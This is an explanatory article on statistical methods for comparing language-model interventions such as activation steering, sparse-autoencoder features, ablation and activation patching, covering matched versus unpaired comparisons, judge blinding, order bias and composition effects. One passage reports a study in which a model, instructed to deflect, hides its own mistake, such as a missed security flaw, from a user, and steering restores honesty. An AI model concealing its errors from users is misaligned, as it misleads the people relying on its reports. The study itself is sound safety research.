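# Matched-cell and unpaired comparisons when measuring what model interventions do to meaning

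## Interventions, semantic effects and experimental cells

A model intervention is a deliberate change to a language model, or to the computation inside it, whose effect on the output researchers then measure. Engineers intervene to control what a model writes, while interpretability researchers, who study how a model computes its output, intervene to find out which internal parts matter for which behaviour. Both groups make claims that an intervention changed the meaning of the output, or that one method changed it more than another. The second kind of claim requires comparing two collections of text. If both methods ran on the same prompts, in the same model, at the same settings, a researcher can subtract one result from the other prompt by prompt. If each method ran on its own examples, some of the gap between the averages may come from the examples, and a table of averages doesn't show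 which kind of comparison was made.

### Ways of changing a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model revises those numbers in turn, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's numbers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses *activation* to mean the list at one layer and one token position. The four methods that follow change activations but not the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

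*Activation steering* adds a vector to a model's activations while it generates text. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues made such a vector by subtracting a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on "Love". They multiplied this vector *v* by a coefficient *c*, which sets the strength, and added the result to the activations *h* of a new prompt, giving *h* + *cv*. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. When they added a similar vector for weddings at the most effective layer of GPT-2-XL (a small model by present standards), more than 90 per cent of completions were about weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without steering.

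A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a *feature*, which researchers label with the concept that seems to activate it. In the notation of *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), an activation is approximately *b* + Σ *z*<sub>f</sub>*d*<sub>f</sub>, where *d*<sub>f</sub> is the direction of feature *f*, *z*<sub>f</sub> is how active it is, and *b* is a constant. Steering with a feature means adding more of *d*<sub>f</sub> to the activation. For example, a researcher can add the direction of a Golden Gate Bridge feature and check whether the model starts to mention the bridge.

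*Ablation* removes something from the model's computation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) distinguishes zero-ablation, which sets a feature's value to zero, from mean-ablation, which sets it to its average over the task. One could zero the bridge feature, ask the model about San Francisco, and check whether the reply still mentions the bridge. If it does, that does not prove the feature is unused. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that redundant pathways can make a feature dispensable under ablation even though the model normally uses it.

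*Activation patching* overwrites activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives this definition and lists other names for the method, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. In an example that Lincroft and colleagues use, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now predicts "Paris", copying that activation was enough to change the answer.

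Researchers also edit weights, retrain the model on new examples, or put an instruction in the prompt, and they compare all of these with steering. So the two interventions being compared may share no mechanism, and can be compared only by the text the model produces.

### Meaning, wording, format and fluency

A *semantic effect* is a change in what the output means, which includes its topic, stance, sentiment and any decision it recommends. A reply that switches from recommending surgery to recommending rest has changed in meaning. A reply that gives the same recommendation in bullet points has changed in format, and one that breaks down into repeated words has lost fluency. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) gives an example of a change in wording alone. Its vectors push a model towards a target word, and on unrelated prompts in mathematics, code and prose the visible differences were about as small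 as "half empty" in place of "mostly empty". A program that counts altered words would register an effect there, even though a reader would see no change in meaning.

A *judge*, which is a person or another language model with a scoring rubric, usually has to make this separation. In *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling models, a judge model scores each output from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporates the target concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. This is sensible if the aim is a usable model, but a difference in overall scores need not reflect a difference in meaning. An output that scores 1 for concept and 2 for each of the others gets 1.5 overall, and so does one that scores 1 for fluency and 2 for each of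 the others.

Even when an intervention changes meaning, the cause may not be the one the researcher intended. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) lists other possible explanations for a steering vector's effect: a direction that disrupts the model generally, an artefact of how the researchers built the vector, or a tendency to oppose the user. Researchers therefore use *control interventions*, which are changes of comparable size without the intended meaning, such as a random direction. Prompt changes raise a related problem, because a researcher who wants to vary the patient's gender in a medical question has to choose words to express it. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore treats any such change as a compound of the variable and its wording.

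### Cells, arms and estimands

A *cell* is one fully specified experimental condition apart from the intervention itself. To specify it, a researcher fixes:

- the prompt
- the model
- the target concept
- the layer
- the strength setting
- the random seed, which governs the sampling of tokens
- the scorer

(Usage varies. For Luo and colleagues a cell is a model paired with a behaviour, which is coarser.)

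Results from Wu and colleagues show why the layer should be listed. On Gemma-2-2B, a steering vector made from a difference of averages scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20, while SAE features scored 0.177 and 0.151. The vector scored higher at both layers, but comparing its layer-20 score with the SAE features' layer-10 score would make the two methods look tied.

An *arm* is the set of all outputs produced under one intervention or control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), for example, compares four arms for each seed at a given strength: steering towards a concept, steering away from it, steering in a random direction, and no steering.

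The table below shows a made-up experiment, small enough to check by hand. The target concept is weddings, and a judge scores how much each output is about weddings, from 0 to 10. The model, layer, seed and judge are the same throughout. Each combination of prompt and strength is a cell, so two prompts and two strengths give four cells. The two interventions are the arms, and each produces one output per cell, for eight outputs in total.

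| Cell | Prompt | Strength | Steering vector | SAE feature | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a diary entry about a rainy day | low | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| 2 | Write a diary entry about a rainy day | high | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | Explain how a bicycle pump works | low | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | Explain how a bicycle pump works | high | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | | | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

A *matched-cell comparison* runs every arm on the same cells, takes the difference within each cell, and then averages the differences. Here the result is zero. An *unpaired comparison* averages each arm over separately drawn examples and subtracts one average from the other. This often happens in an *audit*, where people or a judge read a sample of outputs from each method and label their meaning. Suppose the auditor happens to read the steering vector's outputs from cells 1 and 2 and the SAE feature's outputs from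 cells 3 and 4. The averages are 6.5 and 3, so the steering vector appears to be 3.5 points better. The whole difference comes from the prompts, because the diary prompt makes it easier to bring up a wedding than the bicycle pump prompt does.

Neither comparison means much until its *estimand* is defined. The estimand is the exact quantity the comparison is meant to estimate, including the cells it averages over and the weight each one gets. Different weights give different but valid answers in the case above. The answer is 0 with equal weights on all four cells, +0.5 for a user who only asks for diary entries, and −0.5 for one who only asks about pumps.

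In real experiments, an eligibility rule often determines the estimand. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave image-reading models their own earlier reasoning about a different image, then cut parts of that reasoning while holding the model, current image, question and prompt fixed. Cutting the sentences that carried evidence moved the model's preference towards the current answer by an average of 2.069 in log-probability per token, while cutting an equal length of other text moved it by 0.059. This contrast is well matched within each model. But a pair of images counted only if the model had already answered correctly for both, so the experiment measures the effect on questions the model can already solve. Because eligibility depends on each model's own answers, the eligible pairs may differ across the 16 models, and ranking the models by effect size would be a much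 weaker comparison than the one within each model.

### Potential outcomes

The *potential outcomes* framework is a standard statistical way to describe what a matched comparison aims to measure. It gives every unit one outcome for each treatment the unit might receive. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) traces the framework to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments in the 1920s. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes *Y*<sub>t</sub>(*u*) for the outcome of unit *u* under the treatment and *Y*<sub>c</sub>(*u*) for its outcome under the control. The causal effect on that unit is the difference, *Y*<sub>t</sub>(*u*) − *Y*<sub>c</sub>(*u*).

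Nobody can observe this difference for a single patient, because she either takes the drug this month or does not, and only one of the two outcomes happens. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. One way around it is to give the drug to some patients at random, withhold it from others, and estimate the mean effect over the population. Another is to compare the same unit under both conditions, if it can return to its starting state. Holland's example is a light switch. Most people would say they know what the room looks like with the switch on and with it off, because they assume that the response does not depend on when they flick the switch and that the first flick does not affect the response to the second. Holland called these assumptions temporal stability and causal transience.

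An experimenter can run the same prompt on a language model under each intervention in turn, removing the steering vector and clearing the context between runs so that nothing carries over. In a medical trial, researchers would observe each patient under only one combination of treatments and have to estimate the other outcomes. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) runs these repeated tests on systems that answer from retrieved documents. The experiment has two treatments, adding a supporting passage and deleting an unhelpful one, and tests each question under all four combinations. When asked where the composer of the 1967 film *Far from the Madding Crowd* died, the model answered "2017" with neither treatment, "New York City" with only the addition, "2022" with only the deletion, and "New York City" with both.

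The assumptions can still fail, for example if a company updates a hosted model between runs. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) largely avoided this problem by sending the polite and impolite versions of each prompt to GPT-4-Turbo at the same time, though it measured the length of replies, which is not a semantic effect. The method also extends to interventions made before training. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), all arms for a given seed start from the same weights and train on the same stream of text.

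Sampling randomness remains after a reset. A model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so two runs of one prompt can differ with no intervention. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which restarts a simulated world from a saved checkpoint, found that even reloading and editing the checkpoint can change how the program uses its random numbers, so it compares each edited run with a rerun of the unedited world instead of the original recording. Because of this randomness, a single matched difference is only a noisy measurement of the effect in its cell.

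"Matching" has another meaning in observational research, and the two are easy to confuse. A medical researcher without a trial may pair each patient who took a drug with a patient of the same age and diagnosis who did not. Because the paired patients are similar units rather than the same unit, the comparison needs what Holland calls unit homogeneity, the assumption that both would have responded alike. Careful selection can make this plausible but cannot prove it. Work on language models also uses this kind of matching, and *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses the same word in its methods section. It pairs each activation from one set of texts with its nearest neighbour from another set, and can pair the same neighbour with several activations. It uses the pairs to build steering vectors, not to score them.

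### Noise and bias

An unpaired comparison can be wrong because of noise or bias, and more data reduces only the noise. If both arms are independent random samples from the same set of cells, the difference between their averages is *unbiased but noisy*. It may be misleading in any one sample, but it doesn't systematically favour either arm. If the samples come from different sets of cells, or if a filter has removed some cells from only one arm, the difference is generally *biased*.

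The made-up grid shows both. If an auditor draws two of the four cells at random for the steering vector and, separately, two for the SAE feature, the apparent advantage ranges from −3.5 to +3.5 across the 36 possible combinations but averages exactly zero. Now suppose that only the high-strength outputs survive for the steering vector, while the SAE feature keeps all four cells. The steering vector then averages 6 and the SAE feature 4.5. Repeating the high-strength runs a thousand times would estimate that gap of 1.5 very precisely, but the gap would still be unrelated to which method is better.

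Holland makes the same point in general terms. The average of *Y*<sub>t</sub> over all units and its average over only the units that received the treatment are different quantities. Random assignment makes them equal in expectation, but without it there is no reason why they should be equal.

An unpaired analysis can therefore be sound. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) give the same prompts to a model before and after an intervention, and they criticise earlier tools for not aligning prompts in this way. In their validation step, a judge scores one response at a time, chosen at random from either model, without knowing which model wrote it. The statistical test then compares two groups of scores rather than pairs. Both groups come from the same pool of prompts, so ignoring the pairs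 only reduces precision. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), this is because the differences between easy and hard prompts enter the uncertainty twice.

The toxicity results of Turner and colleagues are harder to interpret because one of the comparisons is between different models. Steering OPT gave a toxicity score of 0.112, against 0.134 for the same model without steering. The score of 0.128 for a rival method, FUDGE, came from an earlier paper and is for GPT-2 Medium. Steered OPT scored 0.016 lower than FUDGE, but that difference reflects both the method and the model, and the two averages are not enough to separate their effects.

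## How a matched-cell comparison is run, from grid to score

A matched-cell comparison takes seven steps. The researcher:

1. defines the question and the estimand
2. lists the cells before seeing any outputs
3. runs every arm, and the unmodified model, on every cell
4. hides from the judge which arm produced each output
5. scores the outputs
6. subtracts one arm's score from the other's within each cell
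7. averages the differences, using weights that were fixed in step 1

The steps are simple, but each prevents a particular error.

### Defining the estimand

For two interventions *a* and *b*, the estimand is a weighted sum over cells:

Σ<sub>c</sub> *w*<sub>c</sub> [*Y*<sub>a</sub>(*c*) − *Y*<sub>b</sub>(*c*)]

Here *Y*<sub>a</sub>(*c*) is the average score that intervention *a* would get in cell *c* over many runs, and the weights *w*<sub>c</sub> add up to 1. To write this down, the researcher has to choose a scoring rule, a set of cells and a set of weights. A researcher who makes those choices after seeing the results can end up with the combination that favours one method, perhaps without noticing.

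The scoring rule alone can decide which output wins. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a judge model scored each steered output from 0 to 100 on how strongly it expressed the target concept, and again on coherence. The main measure was the mean of the two scores, but a separate check used their product divided by 100. Suppose one output scores 100 for concept and 40 for coherence, and another scores 65 for both. The first wins by the mean (70 to 65) but loses by the product (40 to 42).

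The researcher also has to decide what to subtract from what. Fan and colleagues gave image-reading models their own earlier reasoning about a different image. Their primary measure was the change within one model on one question, because models differ in calibration, in output style and in which questions qualify, and a raw average across models can mix those differences with the effect of the intervention. They also report averages over all 16 models, but as summaries of the within-model changes.

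### Listing the cells first

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, edited the weights of five reasoning models to make them less distracted by irrelevant details in maths problems. They tested three edits: one to neurons, one to attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens), and one that combined the two. To build a sample that a judge could read for changes in reasoning, they crossed the five models with five sets of problems and drew 20 questions from each of the 25 groups with a fixed shuffle, which gave 500 model–question instances. They did not filter these by correctness, reasoning length or a judge's preference. They compared all three edits on the same 500 instances, against the same outputs from the unedited models, so a gap between the edits cannot come from the questions.

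Choosing settings after seeing the scores is a subtler version of choosing the cells late. Robertson and colleagues tested five system prompts for each concept, all on the same 100 questions. For the concept "apathetic" on Gemma 3 27B, the five prompts averaged 63.7 and the best scored 76.4. The best steering setting they found scored 74.2, so steering beats the average prompt by 10.5 points but loses to the best prompt by 2.2. They use the average prompt as a reference line, not as a rival method, and call the best prompt an optimistic upper bound because it was chosen using the evaluation questions. The best steering score is optimistic for the same reason. One remedy is to choose each method's settings on separate questions, with the same number of attempts per method, before running the grid.

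### Running every arm, including the unmodified model

Keeping a cell fixed means controlling details that are easy to overlook. Fan and colleagues used paired images of identical resolution, put them at the same point in the conversation, and fixed the image processing, the rules for picking tokens and the maximum reply length within each comparison. If the arms had different length limits, one arm's replies could break off before reaching an answer, and a judge might mistake that for a change in meaning. The random seed and the strength of each intervention also need to be controlled.

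The grid should also include the unmodified model. Its score, *Y*<sub>0</sub>, doesn't affect which of two interventions scores higher, because (*Y*<sub>a</sub> − *Y*<sub>0</sub>) − (*Y*<sub>b</sub> − *Y*<sub>0</sub>) equals *Y*<sub>a</sub> − *Y*<sub>b</sub>. But readers need it to tell whether two tied interventions are both effective or both useless.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used two such baselines. They put Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in 112 scenarios where it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asked about it. Without steering, the model scored 93 out of 100 for honesty when instructed to report truthfully and 24 when instructed to deflect. Adding a constant steering vector under the instructions to deflect raised the score to 75. Relative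 to the two baselines, steering recovered 51 of the 69 points lost. It also lowered coherence from 94 to 89.

Sometimes the intervention must be applied to the baseline too. Fan and colleagues took cases in which a model had read its old reasoning and still answered correctly for the current image. They deleted the evidence from the model's new reasoning, let it continue, and counted how often it reverted to the old answer. The rate rose from 9.81 to 69.01 per cent. Because deleting evidence might unsettle any answer, they made the same deletion in runs where the model had never seen the old reasoning. There the rate rose from 1.34 to 7.17 per cent. Subtracting the smaller rise from the larger leaves 53.38 percentage points, which they attribute to the old reasoning.

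### Hiding the arm from the judge

A judge who knows which output came from the new method may read ambiguous text more generously. A model used as a judge can be biased in the same way. If its instructions mention that an output was steered towards weddings, it may count a passing reference to a white dress as being about weddings. The researcher should therefore remove labels and anything else that reveals which arm an output came from. Fu and colleagues told their judge that it would not learn which output came from the edited model, and they left out labels giving each output's length and whether it had finished. Fan and colleagues gave their judge only the name of the dataset, the possible answers and the reply. Without the image, the judge could not solve the problem itself and mark the reply against its own solution.

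### Scoring outputs alone or side by side

A judge can score each output separately, or read two outputs from the same cell and pick one. Robertson and colleagues used separate scores, which show the size of a difference as well as its direction and let a researcher add another arm later without judging the old outputs again. However, separate scores bunch together. Their judges' average scores correlated at 0.97, but the judges agreed much less on the ranking (0.52 to 0.76) because so many coherence scores fell between 90 and 100.

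Side-by-side judging can separate two outputs that would both score 95, but it doesn't measure how much better one is. Fu and colleagues made their judge choose even when two outputs were very close. The judge also recorded whether the difference was meaningful, but that answer did not affect the count of wins, so a trivial difference counted as much as a large one. Side-by-side judging also takes more judgements. Scoring seven arms separately takes seven per prompt, while comparing every pair takes 21, or 42 if each pair is judged in both orders.

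Herbster and colleagues checked their separate scores with side-by-side judging. The judge, GPT-oss-120B, first scored outputs one at a time, then compared pairs of replies to the same prompt in a tournament between five strengths of one steering method and the two unsteered baselines. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a chess system that turns wins and losses into one number per player, and report that the ratings confirmed the order of the strengths.

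This supports the choice of strength, but each tournament covered a single method, so the tournaments did not test the ranking of the three methods. The same model also judged both times, so any bias it has could appear in both results. For example, constant steering towards compassion at high strengths lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. If the judge tends to mistake length for compassion, it could do so in either format.

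### Order bias

Order bias is a judge's tendency to favour an output because of its position. If a judge picks the first of two equally good outputs 70 per cent of the time, and the edited model's output always comes first, the edited model will win 70 to 30 against an equally good unedited model. Shuffling the order removes this advantage on average.

Showing each pair in both orders is better, because the researcher can then see how often position changes the verdict. Usually, an output wins only if the judge picks it both times. If the imaginary judge's two readings are independent, it will produce 21 per cent wins (0.7 × 0.3), 21 per cent losses and 58 per cent disagreements, so its bias shows up as disagreements instead of favouring one output.

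Fu and colleagues followed this rule. They asked which of two outputs spent a smaller share of its reasoning on the irrelevant detail, and put the question to GPT-6 Luna for 500 instances, three edits and two orders, or 3,000 requests in all. They then repeated the exercise with two other judges. These are the results for the neuron edit, as percentages of the 500 instances:

| Judge | Edited model less distracted | Unedited model less distracted | Orders disagree |
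|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 51.6 | 4.4 | 42.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.2 | 10.2 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41.6 | 21.0 | 37.4 |

(The other 2 per cent for Luna are comparisons with a missing or unusable reply. They stay in the total.)

All three judges favoured the edited model, but the margin between wins and losses ranged from 21 to 47 points on the same outputs. Luna and Haiku leaned towards opposite positions, so showing the outputs in a single fixed order would have pushed their results in opposite directions. If only the decisive cases were reported, Luna's record would be 258 wins out of 280, or 92 per cent, and readers would not see that its verdict depended on the order in 210 other cases.

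An unbiased judge will also waver between two outputs that are nearly the same, so disagreement between orders doesn't prove order bias. A judge that tossed a coin every time would produce 25 per cent wins, 25 per cent losses and 50 per cent disagreements. Luna's figures for the attention-head edit were fairly close to that, at 26.4, 20.2 and 50.8 per cent. Repeated wording, which can be measured without a judge, also suggests that this edit left the outputs nearly the same. The unedited models repeated wording from the irrelevant detail in 63.9 per cent of responses, compared with 63.5 per cent after the attention-head edit and 14.4 per cent after the neuron edit.

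### One judge and one rubric for every arm

To measure how much the choice of judge matters, Robertson and colleagues had three judge models score the same 88,000 responses, which covered 20 concepts with 40 settings each. The mean concept score was 59.2 with Gemma 3 12B as the judge, 47.7 with GPT-4.1 mini and 40.1 with Nova 2 Lite. So if a researcher scored one arm with Gemma and the other with Nova, the first arm would score about 19 points higher even if the outputs were identical. The two arms can easily end up with different judges when a paper copies a rival method's score from an earlier publication.

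Using one judge for both arms removes a constant difference of this kind, because it cancels in the subtraction, but judges can still disagree in other ways. The judges' average scores for each setting correlated at between 0.82 and 0.94, so they broadly agreed on which settings had more effect. But all three picked the same best steering setting for only 9 of the 20 concepts. Two of the three agreed for another 7, and all three differed for the remaining 4. A claim that a particular layer and strength work best may therefore depend on the judge. Researchers can test this by scoring every arm again with a second judge, as Robertson and colleagues did, rather than dividing the arms between judges.

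The rubric also has to stay the same across arms. The honesty judge in Herbster and colleagues' study received a statement of what the model had done wrong, and the rubric gave low scores to replies that suppressed it. A judge without that statement could easily give a high score to a polite reply that omits the mistake. If only one arm's judge had the statement, the comparison would largely be between two definitions of honesty.

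### What blind human labels add

A second judge model may make the same mistakes as the first. Human labels are slower and more expensive to collect, but researchers can check the judge models against them. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used human labels in an ablation study of Minerva-7B, an Italian language model. They started with 25 prompts on which the model's answer accepted a falsehood even though the researchers could read the correct answer from its activations. Most of these prompts presupposed the falsehood, as in a question about the population of "London, capital of France".

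The researchers ran each prompt through four arms, which differed only in the direction removed from the activations: the false word's, a random one, an unrelated word's, or the true word's. They pooled and shuffled the outputs from the false-word and random arms, and two people labelled them without knowing which arm each came from. Removing the false word's direction corrected 11 of the 25 answers, and removing a random direction corrected none. The researchers checked the other two arms with an automatic search for the right answer, which found no corrections.

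The human labels mattered because that automatic search was unreliable. It counted some answers as corrected that had been right all along, that named the right thing but were still false, or that had become worse. The labels also showed that the intervention made 3 of the 25 answers worse.

The two annotators agreed on whether the answer had been corrected in 84 per cent of the false-word outputs. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this. One annotator counted 13 corrections (52 per cent) and the other 11 (44 per cent), so two people labelling at random at those rates would agree 0.52 × 0.44 + 0.48 × 0.56 = 50 per cent of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68. On a finer scale with five labels, agreement fell to 68 per cent and kappa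 to 0.54 (one passage of the paper gives 0.45). Davide and Collovà therefore based their main result on the two-way distinction alone.

In an earlier round, one of the two annotators was a language model. Over fifty outputs, it used only three of the five labels and never chose "degraded", so a study that relied on it alone would have reported no harm from the intervention. It did well on the two-way question, where its kappa with the human annotator was 0.76, higher than the 0.68 between the two humans, and both rounds ended with the same eleven corrections. A model judge may be good enough for a coarse question, but checking this requires some human labels.

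Blinding was probably imperfect here. Removing a random direction left 18 of the 25 outputs unchanged, whereas removing the false word's direction left 3 unchanged, so anyone who could see the original answer next to the new one could often guess the arm. Removing the true word's direction changed only 12 outputs, compared with 22 for the false word's. This weakens Davide and Collovà's argument that the two removals disturb the model about equally and that disturbance is therefore ruled out as the explanation.

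### Subtracting and averaging

If the grid is complete and both arms weight the cells the same way, the average of the within-cell differences equals the difference between the two arms' averages. Subtracting within cells is still useful because it shows whether an average of zero comes from no effect in any cell or from +4 in half the cells and −4 in the rest. It also reveals any cell where one arm has no output.

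Averaging percentage changes can give a different result from calculating the percentage change in the average. Suppose an intervention shortens one reply from 100 tokens to 50 and leaves another at 1,000. The average of the two percentage changes is −25 per cent, but the average length falls by only 4.5 per cent, from 550 to 525. Fu and colleagues state that their length figures are changes in the average.

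The researcher still has to decide how to weight the cells. The made-up example below compares a steering vector with an SAE feature on three prompts. The researcher tried four strengths on the diary prompt and one on each of the others, and ran both interventions in all six cells.

| Prompt | Target concept | Cells | Average difference (vector minus feature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a diary entry about a rainy day | weddings | 4 | +2 |
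| Explain how a bicycle pump works | weddings | 1 | 0 |
| Suggest a recipe for lunch | the sea | 1 | −2 |

- **Equal weight per cell:** (4 × 2 + 0 − 2) / 6 = +1, so the steering vector wins.
- **Equal weight per prompt:** (2 + 0 − 2) / 3 = 0, a tie.
- **Equal weight per concept:** weddings average +1 over two prompts and the sea averages −2, which gives −0.5, so the SAE feature wins.

All three calculations use the same perfectly matched data. Weighting by cell is the hardest to defend here, since the diary prompt dominates only because the researcher happened to try more strengths on it. Weighting by prompt suits a claim about typical requests, and weighting by concept suits a claim about how well a method works across concepts. A researcher who chooses the weighting after seeing the results can report any of the three outcomes.

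In real studies the gaps are usually smaller. Fan and colleagues attribute 53.38 points to old reasoning in aggregate, but the figure is 49.74 if each of the 16 models gets equal weight. Fu and colleagues weighted their five sets of problems equally, although one set, GSM-Symbolic, supplied about half of all the questions. With that weighting, the combined edit raised their eight-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on problems with irrelevant details by 15.4 points. The gain on GSM-Symbolic was only 6.8 points, so weighting every question equally would lower the overall gain to about 12.

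## How different mixes of examples create an apparent advantage

A matched comparison gives each cell the same weight in both arms. In an unpaired comparison, each arm's weights depend on how many of its examples came from each kind of cell. Including more of the prompts on which every method does well raises an arm's average, whether or not its method is better. The part of the gap between arms that comes from their different weights is the *composition difference*. Researchers can calculate it if they know which kind of cell each output came from and how well each method does on each kind.

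### Splitting the gap in two

Sort the cells into types, such as easy and hard prompts. For any one type, let *w*<sub>A</sub> be the share of method A's examples that belong to it, and let *m*<sub>A</sub> be A's success rate on it. A's overall success rate is the sum of *w*<sub>A</sub>*m*<sub>A</sub> over all types, and B's is the sum of *w*<sub>B</sub>*m*<sub>B</sub>. Each type therefore contributes *w*<sub>A</sub>*m*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*m*<sub>B</sub> to the gap, which equals

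½(*w*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>)(*m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub>) + (*w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>) · ½(*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>)

To check this, multiply out both products. The terms *w*<sub>A</sub>*m*<sub>B</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub>*m*<sub>A</sub> each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Adding up the types gives the whole gap:

Σ ½(*w*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>)(*m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub>) + Σ (*w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>) · ½(*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>)

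The first sum compares the methods within each type and weights each type by its average share in the two arms. The second sum is the composition difference. It is zero if the two arms have the same mix or if every type has the same average success rate.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this decomposition in 1955, in *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates*. Demographers needed it because a country with many old people can have a higher overall death rate than its neighbour even if its death rate is lower at every age. Keiding and Clayton, biostatisticians who wrote a history of such adjustments, relate the choice of approach to the distinction between a ratio of averages and an average of ratios. The first corresponds to an unpaired comparison and the second to a matched one.

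In a hypothetical example, method A succeeds on 80 per cent of easy prompts and 20 per cent of hard ones. Method B succeeds on 85 and 25 per cent, so it is 5 points better on both types. An auditor reads 100 outputs from each method, but 80 of A's come from easy prompts and only 20 of B's do.

| Prompt type | A: outputs | A: successes | B: outputs | B: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 17 (85%) |
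| Hard | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| All | 100 | 68 (68%) | 100 | 37 (37%) |

A leads by 31 points. Easy and hard prompts each have an average share of one half, so the first sum is ½ × (−5) + ½ × (−5) = −5. A's share of easy prompts is 60 points higher than B's, and its share of hard prompts is 60 points lower. The average success rates are 82.5 per cent on easy prompts and 22.5 per cent on hard ones, so the second sum is 0.6 × 82.5 − 0.6 × 22.5 = +36. A's 31-point lead therefore combines a 5-point deficit within each prompt type with a 36-point gain from having more easy prompts.

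Less lopsided samples can also produce the wrong winner. With two types of prompt, the composition difference is the difference in shares multiplied by the gap in success rates between easy and hard prompts, which is 60 points here. A overtakes B when its share of easy prompts is more than 8.3 points higher than B's. If 55 per cent of A's prompts and 45 per cent of B's are easy, A scores 53 per cent and B scores 52.

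Subtracting the unmodified model's score from each arm helps, but it may not be enough. Suppose the unmodified model succeeds on 60 per cent of the easy prompts and 10 per cent of the hard ones. It would score 50 per cent on A's sample and 20 per cent on B's. A improves on that baseline by 18 points and B by 17, so A still appears to lead, but by 1 point instead of 31. A keeps this lead because both methods help more on easy prompts (by 20 and 25 points) than on hard ones (by 10 and 15). With two types of prompt, subtracting the baseline removes the composition difference only if the average improvement is the same for both types.

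If the gap between the methods varies by type, the split also depends on the choice of weights. In the earlier wedding example, the steering vector led by 3.5 points in the auditor's two samples. With averaged shares as weights, all 3.5 points are attributed to the prompts. With the steering vector's shares, the figure is 3 points, and with the SAE feature's shares, it is 4.

The auditor in that example couldn't have calculated any of these splits. She had read no pump explanations from the steering vector and no diary entries from the SAE feature, so half of the success rates in the formula were missing. If both arms contain some outputs of every type, a researcher can fill in the formula and also reweight the arms to a common mix.

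### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call it *Simpson's paradox* when one option does better in every group but worse overall. According to *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025), Simpson described the effect in 1951, Pearson and Yule had mentioned similar ones in 1899 and 1903, and Blyth introduced the name in 1972. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) argues that it isn't a paradox, because it involves no contradiction. People expect the overall rate to be the plain average of the group rates, but it isn't when the groups differ in size. In that paper's example, one option succeeds in 14 of 20 cases in the first group and 18 of 60 in the second, while the other succeeds in 36 of 60 and 4 of 20. The first option is 10 points better in each group but 10 points worse overall (32 of 80 against 40 of 80), even though both options have the same number of cases.

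If the two arms have the same mix of examples, a method with a lower success rate on every type must also have a lower success rate overall. This guarantee is a strong reason to use a matched grid, but it depends on the final score being an average over outputs, and some common statistics are not averages.

Researchers use AUROC to judge whether an uncertainty score can pick out a model's mistakes. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compared all 595 pairs of 35 uncertainty methods on the same 11,019 answers from one language model, covering four tasks. In the half of the data held out for confirmation, it found 66 comparisons in which one method had the higher AUROC on each of the four tasks but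 the lower AUROC on some mixture of them.

The two methods in each pair had scored the same answers, so the mix did not differ between them. The reversals happen because AUROC on pooled data also compares wrong answers from one task with right answers from another. Movahhedrad and colleagues construct an example in which one score ranks perfectly within each group but places everything in one group above everything in the other. With two groups of equal size, its AUROC is 1 in each group and 0.75 when pooled. A second score has an AUROC of 0.8 in each group and also 0.8 when pooled, so it beats the first on the pooled data. All 66 reversals disappeared when the researchers adjusted each method's scores to have the same distribution in every task.

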